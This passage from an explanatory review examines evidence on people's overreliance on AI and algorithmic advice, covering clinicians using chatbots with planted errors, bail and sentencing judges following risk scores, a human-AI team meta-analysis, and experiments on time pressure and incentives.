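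These were errors of omission rather than acceptance of a wrong diagnosis. The readers saw no mark and apparently took its absence as reassurance. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images than in the unaided round (0.44 against 0.47 fixations per second, for example).

However, the readers did better with the AI on images that it had wrongly marked as suspicious. They correctly cleared 39 per cent of these images with the AI and 21 per cent without it, the opposite of what happened with the chest X-rays. The scores that the system displayed may explain this. It scored each mark out of 100, and in one normal mammogram that the study illustrates, the three marks scored only 35, 35 and 10. Such low scores could have reassured a reader who was already worried about that image. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it when working alone, but only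 two did with the AI.

Ten readers are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers had included many of the AI's mistakes in the test set. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in that set, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many it misses in ordinary screening.

### A wrong chatbot or a wrong colleague

In principle, doctors can ignore a chatbot even more easily than a mark on an image, because they can choose not to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual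 reference sources.

Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

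Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored each diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. Participants given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given the planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second.

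The 14 points are an average over all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. Some physicians never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

The trial does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. As Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. Qazi, Ali and colleagues went on to test whether nudges could reduce automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

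The lower scores may also have little to do with machines. The trial's title attributes them to automation bias, but wrong information can mislead people whatever its source. A physician may also reach the wrong diagnosis after reading a plausible but false account of a case in a textbook or hearing one from a senior colleague. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it had only two groups and both used ChatGPT, according to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025).

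To distinguish overreliance on algorithms from overreliance on advice in general, a study would need a group that received the same wrong recommendations attributed to a human consultant. If that group's scores also fell by 14 points, the problem would be how physicians treat advice in general. If they fell by only 5, the other 9 points would be due to the advice coming from a machine. Testing whether physicians do worse with a partly wrong chatbot than with no chatbot would require a separate group that received no recommendations.

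In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with the help of written advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had produced all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, even though the radiologists among them rated advice as poorer when it carried the AI label.

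The source can still matter in other circumstances. In a 2023 follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received only correct advice and were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI. Neither experiment involved a chatbot that writes fluent paragraphs and answers follow-up questions, so a version of Qazi's trial with a human consultant might produce different results.

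The distinction makes little difference to the patient, since a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whichever adviser suggested it. It matters more for choosing a remedy. A warning about machines might help if doctors trust them too much, but if doctors are simply poor at spotting a plausible error, they need a way to check the advice.

### A label that the patients contradicted

Doctors who accept a wrong diagnosis in a written case never find out that it was wrong. In practice, they would see whether their patients recovered and might correct themselves. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether seeing outcomes leads physicians to correct themselves. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, who imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. An AI had supposedly classified each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or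 slightly sensitive to the drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The classification was wrong. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label, so the drug's true effectiveness was the difference, 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so its effectiveness was zero. At the end, the physicians judged how effective the drug had been for each type of patient.

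| Experiment and patient's label | Share of patients given the drug | Average judgement of effectiveness | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, slightly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, slightly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug far more often to patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and afterwards still believed that it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, they therefore withheld the drug from many patients who would have benefited. In the second, they also failed to notice that the drug did nothing.

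The physicians' own treatment decisions made the mistake harder to notice. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with about 48 per cent of the others, because more of them had received the drug. A physician who tracked only recoveries would have thought the AI's label was right. To discover the error, she had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only. In the second experiment, she had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

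In both experiments, the judgements for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps the physicians were reporting how often people recovered after taking the drug, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. That would be an ordinary error about cause and effect, which the AI's label made worse by steering the drug towards one group.

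In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. The researchers had expected physicians with a favourable view of AI to follow the label more closely, but this is another case in which measures of trust did not predict reliance.

The physicians had very little else to go on. They knew nothing about a patient's history or other illnesses, and they were not told whether anyone had validated the AI, so they may have assumed that someone had. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is sensible because researchers test those classifications on far more patients than one doctor sees. To test this label properly, the physicians would have had to withhold a promising drug from people who were supposed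 to benefit from it. Doing so would harm no one in a simulation, but it would be hard to justify on a ward.

The experiments also did not include physicians who saw the same labels from a human source. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among members of the public, and its instructions did not explicitly say that the labels came from an AI. So people may trust an official-looking classification whether a person or an AI produced it.

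### Copied errors

Most of the experiments so far gave people one suggestion at a time, which was either right or wrong. But a chatbot's answer can run to several paragraphs with one false statement in the middle. To study this, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the answers of a chatbot built on GPT-4 and had 77 participants recruited through two universities use it (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*).

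In one task, participants summarised a 700-word scientific article with help from a chatbot, and the researchers had prepared 11 errors for the chatbot's summary. For example, it said that sneezing flushes out "cells", where the article said particulates. In another task, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that gave 20 pieces of false information, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city. They also ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors and give plausible reasons for them if asked.

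For the summary and the trip, a participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors that ended up in the final text. For the ranking, it reflected how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it. Liu and colleagues also recorded every click, scroll and paste, and looked for patterns that distinguished high scorers from low scorers.

In the trip task, people who kept many of the chatbot's errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at once, and edited little. People who kept few errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. They also tended to read the task through before using the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves, while people who kept many errors went back to it for each item.

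Some high scorers did have doubts. In one pattern from the ranking task, participants paused for a long time, typed and deleted text, questioned the chatbot and then adopted its answer anyway. Asking a source to justify its answer is not really a check, and it did not protect these participants because the chatbot answered every question with a convincing defence of the error.

These results are better evidence of what overreliance looks like than of how common it is. The researchers instructed participants to use the chatbot and set the time limits so that they would need it. The score also counts errors in the final text, whether or not the participant noticed them. A participant could leave out most of the errors without spotting any by writing a very short summary, whereas pasting whole paragraphs would automatically include the errors in them. The link between pasting and overreliance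 is therefore partly a result of how overreliance was measured. Some of the patterns also come from very few people, such as the one involving doubt, which appeared in a group of nine.

### Better than the person, worse than the AI

Experiments with planted errors show that people accept bad advice, but they don't measure how much good advice helps. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined the overall effect by combining 370 results from 106 experiments, all of which measured how well people and AI performed separately and together.

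On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64 (the d of the last section with a small correction for sample size). But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23.

That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. The average therefore depends partly on how many experiments of each kind researchers happened to run.

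Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a set of experiments that varied the task but kept the design, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent. Together they were right 69 per cent of the time, four points below the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and together they reached 90 per cent.

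Both overreliance and underreliance can produce a shortfall like the one in the hotel task. In a yes-or-no task, only disagreements between the person and the AI can change the result, so:

final score − AI's score = wrong recommendations rejected − right recommendations rejected

A person does worse than the AI when she rejects more right recommendations than wrong ones. Underreliance causes this directly, because she rejects more right recommendations. Overreliance contributes because she rejects fewer wrong ones, which leaves less to offset the right ones she rejected.

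The final score doesn't reveal which of the two was the bigger problem. Suppose that the person's errors in the hotel task are independent of the AI's, as in the first section's hundred decisions. In a hundred reviews, only the AI is then right in about 33, and only the person in about 15. Very different people could end up with 69 correct answers:

| What the person does when she disagrees with the AI | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
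|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every wrong recommendation and 88% of right ones | 4.0 | 14.9 | 69 |
| Accepts half of the wrong ones and 65% of right ones | 11.4 | 7.4 | 69 |
| Accepts no wrong ones and 43% of right ones | 18.9 | 0 | 69 |

The person in the top row needs to be more alert to the AI's mistakes, while the person in the bottom row needs to trust it more. A warning that AI can be wrong might help the first person, but it would probably make the second trust it even less.

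Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to rely on it. Again assuming independent errors, people in the bird task would have settled about 86 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly, compared with 61 per cent if they had always kept their own answer. In the hotel review task, they would have settled only about 60 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent if they had always followed the AI. These rough estimates fit the hypothesis, but they come from two tasks.

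All the experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so it contains little about chatbots. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Only 34 results came from tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image. In those tasks, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19), but the gain was not statistically significant. AI systems have become much more capable since 2023. If a person's involvement still lowers accuracy when the AI does better alone, it now does so in more tasks.

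A later trial, described by Sánchez, fits the pattern. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians in Qazi's trial lost points by accepting bad advice, but those in this trial gained almost nothing from a model that scored much higher than they did. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, or had not known how to question the model effectively, but they did not test either explanation.

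## Do judges, officials and doctors defer to algorithms at work?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew which recommendations were wrong, and had often planted the errors themselves. Records from courts, agencies and hospitals show what an algorithm recommended and what a person then decided, but often not what the right decision would have been.

The most detailed field evidence comes from American courts, where many judges see a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Most of these scores come from simple checklists that add points for facts such as earlier convictions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied sentencing in Virginia, which in 2002 introduced a statewide score for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud offences. Virginia wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of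 jail or prison. If someone scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation.

The other two studies concern bail, which sets the conditions for leaving jail before trial and often requires a payment. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 131,000 cases in Kentucky. Judges there could already learn whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new state law also recommended release without payment for the low and moderate groups.

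*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention only for a score of 6, which about 16 per cent of defendants received.

| Setting | Recommendation | How often judges departed from it | Difference at the cut-off |
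|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sentencing | Alternative to jail or prison | More than half the time | 6 points less likely to go to jail or prison |
| Kentucky, bail | Release without payment | Slightly more than half the time | 5 to 6 points more likely to get release without payment |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Release | 12% | See next row |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Detention | 54% | 14 points less likely to leave jail before trial |

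The last column compares defendants with similar scores on either side of a cut-off, who received different recommendations. This comparison gives a better idea of how much the recommendations changed judges' decisions than the rate of agreement does.

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges agreed with the algorithm in 82 per cent of cases, but that figure alone does not show that they deferred to it. The algorithm recommended release for 84 per cent of defendants, and 83 per cent left jail before trial. A judge who released 83 per cent of defendants at random would have agreed with the algorithm about 72 per cent of the time (0.84 × 0.83 + 0.16 × 0.17).

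A judge who rejects a recommendation may still trust the algorithm to rank defendants by risk, but think that the legislature wanted to release too many of them. Before the Kentucky law, judges set no money bail in only about a third of cases. Albright calculates that recommending no money bail for scores below 4 would have matched this practice, but the law did so for scores below 14.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

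A judge may well hear about it if someone she releases commits a crime, but she won't find out if someone she detains would have stayed out of trouble. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him.

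The same problem affects any attempt to measure overreliance in these courts. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges followed a recommendation to detain in roughly 2,800 cases. The agreement rate is the same whether all of those defendants would have broken the conditions of release or none would have, so it can't show how often the judges were wrong to follow the algorithm.

Because these outcomes are unknown, Angelova and colleagues considered two extremes, in which either none or all of the detained defendants would have missed court or faced a new arrest if released. Between those extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

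Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's almost random assignment of judges among people arrested at the same time and place. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. For all defendants below a given score, the researchers measured how the rate of misconduct (missing court or a new arrest) varied with the share that a judge released. They then extended this relationship to an imaginary judge who released everyone below that score, which gave them an estimate for the whole group, including the people whom real judges had detained.

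They used these estimates to compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same proportion of defendants. If a judge released 80 per cent, for example, the algorithm released the 80 per cent it scored as least risky. A judge therefore didn't do badly just because she was stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges were no better than chance at choosing when to override it.

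For most of these judges, then, the harmful error was relying too little on the algorithm. This result depends on the extrapolation to people who never left jail, though Angelova and colleagues found similar results with other estimation methods. The results were also similar under narrower definitions of misconduct, such as new violent offences alone.

### What a judge knows and the algorithm doesn't

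Unlike participants in the hotel-review experiment, who read the same text as the classifier, a judge often has information that the algorithm doesn't use. This can be a good reason to reject its advice. Angelova and colleagues reproduce a report on one defendant for whom the algorithm recommended release with regular check-ins. A court officer advised the judge to override the algorithm, writing that the defendant posed a threat to a victim, a witness or the community, that there was evidence of mental illness, and that he was already on release for similar charges.

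More information only helps if the judge can tell which parts matter. In a survey, the judges who did better than the algorithm put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require payment, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court records suggest these other judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or be arrested again.

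These lower-performing judges also reacted more strongly to unrelated bad news. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct rates did not detectably improve. The two groups had similar experience and political affiliations, but the higher-performing judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

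Research in other workplaces also suggests that overriding advice often makes decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires. They also cite research on written treatment guidelines, which aren't algorithms but can give doctors and patients a similar choice about whether to follow advice. In one study, most departures from a guideline for patients with an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

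### When preventing crime is not the only aim

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city are allowed to consider a defendant's characteristics only if these are relevant to the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges have other aims, including punishment and rehabilitation, so a poor result on reoffending doesn't by itself show that they were wrong to depart from an algorithm's score.

Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's tool shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones. The overall rate of imprisonment for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

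Part of the explanation is how judges treated young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so they tend to get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

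Suppose a judge sees that a 19-year-old has a high risk score and gives him probation anyway. If the only purpose of the sentence is to prevent crime, she has probably relied on the score too little. But if he also deserves a lighter punishment because of his age, she may have correctly used the score as one consideration among several. We can't tell from the sentencing records which view is right.

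The tool also had limited power to predict crime. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better one, but even under ideal conditions their predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. The scores could still sort many defendants by risk, but it is unclear how much they added to what judges already knew.

### Following the advice for some people and not others

A judge may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. For example, she might accept a high risk score for a black defendant but look for reasons to doubt the same score for a white one. Her overall rate of agreement with the algorithm could look normal even if the consequences fell mainly on one group.

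In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high risk scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, racial differences in sentencing grew after it was introduced, partly because of this uneven leniency and partly because black defendants had higher scores on average. They found no evidence that the tool increased racial differences across the state, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise in sentence length for black defendants.

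This doesn't prove selective adherence, because Virginia's judges already sentenced black and white defendants differently without the tool and may have carried on doing so regardless of what it recommended. Defendants with the same score can also differ in ways the score leaves out. A clearer test would give decision-makers identical cases and advice and change only the defendant's group.

### Sharing the blame

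After Kentucky's 2011 law, release without payment rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could usually learn a defendant's risk level before the law, and Albright estimates that they used it in about 80 per cent of cases, so a recommendation should have changed very little if it only gave them information.

Some judges may have started paying attention to risk levels only when the law required it. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 per cent rise in lenient decisions near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk must have been obvious.

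Albright's explanation is that judges faced less blame for mistakes when they followed the recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the state's recommendation, which shifts some of the blame to the legislature. On this view, a recommendation can change a decision without changing what anyone believes about the defendant.

The results fit this explanation, but Albright had no direct measure of how much judges feared blame. Judges may have followed a recommendation partly because it was set by law, which would be deference to the legislature rather than to the algorithm. Overriding it also took a little extra effort, because they had to give a reason, though this could be as brief as telling a court officer "flight risk" over the phone.

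Something similar may have happened with a separate Virginia tool for sex offenders, which allowed longer sentences for those with high scores. Average sentences fell after its introduction, the opposite of what its designers intended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient. In interviews, many judges told them that a judge faced larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who wouldn't have.

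Public scrutiny can also make judges more likely to follow harsher recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The higher stakes made these judges rely on the algorithm more, but this apparently didn't improve their decisions. A laboratory experiment that offers a small bonus for right answers can't reproduce this pressure.

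Officials outside the courts can respond strongly to recommendations too. Albright describes research by David Hausman on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which uses a risk tool to help decide whom to detain. After the agency removed the tool's recommendations to release people, release rates fell by 50 per cent. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so we can't tell from Hausman's data how much of the fall each change caused.

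### Fifteen seconds with a referral report

Doctors in a busy hospital have little time to check advice, which could make them rely on it more than they would in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes before their appointment, some with help from staff. The chatbot then prepared a report for the specialist with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the report gave only age and sex.

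Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the chatbot's report. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot without help and 4.4 minutes for patients who hadn't used it. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for making decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features.

Tao and colleagues planned in advance to check whether doctors were copying the chatbot's conclusions. They trained a computer program to tell from a doctor's notes whether the visit had included a chatbot report. The program did no better than chance, and separate comparisons of diagnoses, tests and treatment plans found no significant differences between visits with and without a report. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot had written.

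That conclusion is too strong. Tao and colleagues had the specialists view the report on the patient's phone to stop them from copying its text into their notes, but a doctor could still read a diagnosis there and write it down in her own words.

The test also can't detect deference when the doctor would have reached the same conclusion anyway, which is why Schemmer and colleagues left such cases out of their measures. Advice could affect the notes only if it differed from the doctor's own judgement, and a few such cases would be hard to find among several hundred.

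A later comparison found that the chatbot's reports and the doctors' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7 per cent of cases and on which tests to order in 70.7 per cent. Most of the remaining cases had no doctor's notes to compare, and the two clearly disagreed in less than 6 per cent. Where a comparison was possible, they agreed more than nine times out of ten. But the standard was fairly generous, since the chatbot could list up to three possible diagnoses and accepted alternatives counted as agreement.

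Such high agreement could mean that the chatbot was usually right and the doctors independently reached the same conclusions, or that doctors accepted its suggestions, including some wrong ones, without much thought. Tao and colleagues asked experts to rate the quality of the reports and notes but did not independently establish each patient's true condition, so the trial can't show how often doctors made a mistake by following the chatbot.

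To measure overreliance in this clinic, researchers would need a reliable diagnosis for each patient, for example from later test results or from specialists who had not seen the chatbot's report. They would then have to find the cases where the chatbot was wrong and compare them with similar cases where the doctor had received no report. If the chatbot was wrong in only a few cases in a hundred, they would need many more patients than an experiment with planted errors would. But doctors could not ethically run such an experiment on people waiting for treatment.

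## What makes overreliance more or less likely?

The specialists who read a chatbot's report in 15 seconds could have checked it more carefully, but only by seeing fewer patients or giving each one less time. Anyone who receives a recommendation faces a similar trade-off. In a simple model, a person checks a recommendation when

expected gain in accuracy × stake > effort of checking

The expected gain from checking a recommendation is the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that a check would correct it, times the loss avoided by correcting it. Suppose a wrong route from a navigation app would delay a driver by 40 minutes, and looking up road closures takes one minute and would reveal any mistake. If she thinks the app is wrong one time in 100, she should expect checking to save 24 seconds on average, which is less than the minute it takes. She should check if she thinks the app is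 wrong one time in 20, because the average saving is then two minutes.

In the model, her reliance depends on what she believes about the app, which may be mistaken. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models of reliance with similar factors: how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. They add that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may accept an answer without checking it when a task demands more than they can give.

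Few people actually do this calculation, but the model predicts that they will check advice more when the rewards for accuracy are larger, and less when they are short of time or the advice has long been correct.

### Seven puzzles and a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint, reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes quickly to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

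The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. About a third worked on puzzles alone, and the others could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) on each puzzle as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest. It gave a short rationale either way.

| Condition | Correct answers |
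|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

The second figure has attracted the most attention. For example, Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, wrote in The Next Web that people accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time. Many of these people would have made the same mistake without the chatbot, because its wrong answers were the ones that these puzzles tempt people to give, and participants without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong. The wrong advice lowered accuracy from 45.8 per cent without a chatbot to 31.5 per cent, or by about 14 points. Wharton Executive Education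 (2026), at the researchers' own university, also presents the result as a fall from the unaided baseline, which it rounds to 15 points.

The 14-point fall is an average that includes puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. If an unopened chatbot made no difference, the whole fall came from the 53 per cent of puzzles on which they consulted it, and wrong advice produced about 27 extra errors per hundred consultations. This is a large effect, but only a third of what the 80 per cent figure seems to imply.

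People with the chatbot also solved more puzzles overall (about 51 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone), even though it was wrong about half the time. Correct advice raised the success rate by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, so a chatbot that people used in the same way would have helped on average if it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. That threshold is low because most people fail these puzzles. On a task that people usually get right, correct advice can help less and wrong advice can do more harm.

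Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, about twice as much as it raised their accuracy. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

### Less time to check

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, the 485 participants could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. According to the checking model, people in a hurry should accept more wrong advice.

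The 30-second limit lowered people's accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent without the chatbot, and from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent with it. But participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent). Participants also used the chatbot slightly less often under the limit. Typing a question and reading the reply takes up much of the 30 seconds, so the limit made it harder to ask for advice as well as to check it.

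Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a different effect in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. They had limited time for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

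In about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, a pathologist who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but the estimates in them were further from the truth when time was short. The pathologists also gave the AI's estimates more weight under time pressure. No such increase in reliance appeared in the puzzle experiment, perhaps partly because participants had to accept or reject the chatbot's answer, whereas a pathologist could move part of the way towards the AI's number.

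The 7 per cent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the 80 per cent in the puzzle experiment. Some of the reversals may also be unrelated to the AI, because an expert who looks at the same image two weeks later may give a different estimate anyway.

Earlier results on time pressure also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance.

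Like time pressure, having several tasks at once can make overreliance more likely, because people may stop watching the task that a machine seems to be handling well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. However, Rosbach and colleagues note that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, possibly because the output is hard to verify. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also cites a review of clinical software that found that the effort needed to verify the output was one of the factors behind automation bias.

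### Rewards, penalties and feedback

In their third experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave tried to make participants more careful. Some of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among participants who consulted the chatbot, those given these incentives and feedback rejected 42.3 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for the rest. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6. So they got better at telling when the chatbot was wrong, rather than simply becoming more suspicious of it.

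The accuracy figures are less encouraging.

| Condition | Correct, no rewards or feedback | Correct, with rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot (one puzzle each) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available, with the wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. With wrong advice, participants did about 12 points worse than they did unaided when they had no rewards and feedback, and about 19 points worse when they had both. This difference could be due to chance, since each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback made wrong advice less harmful. Perhaps people rejected more wrong answers mainly because they had solved more of the puzzles themselves.

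This experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) offered money without telling people how they were doing. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong.

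In one of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining to answer. Among those with access to the chatbot, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 10 to 17 per cent and reduced the number of questions on which people sought its advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six. But people with neither a chatbot nor money at stake still did better, with 28 per cent correct.

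People with access to a chatbot seldom admitted that they didn't know an answer, even when they could lose money. In one experiment, when no money was at stake, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. In a later experiment, participants saw a reminder of the stakes before every question. Having money at stake raised the share of questions they declined to answer from 2 to 8 per cent with the chatbot, and from 32 to 41 per cent without it.

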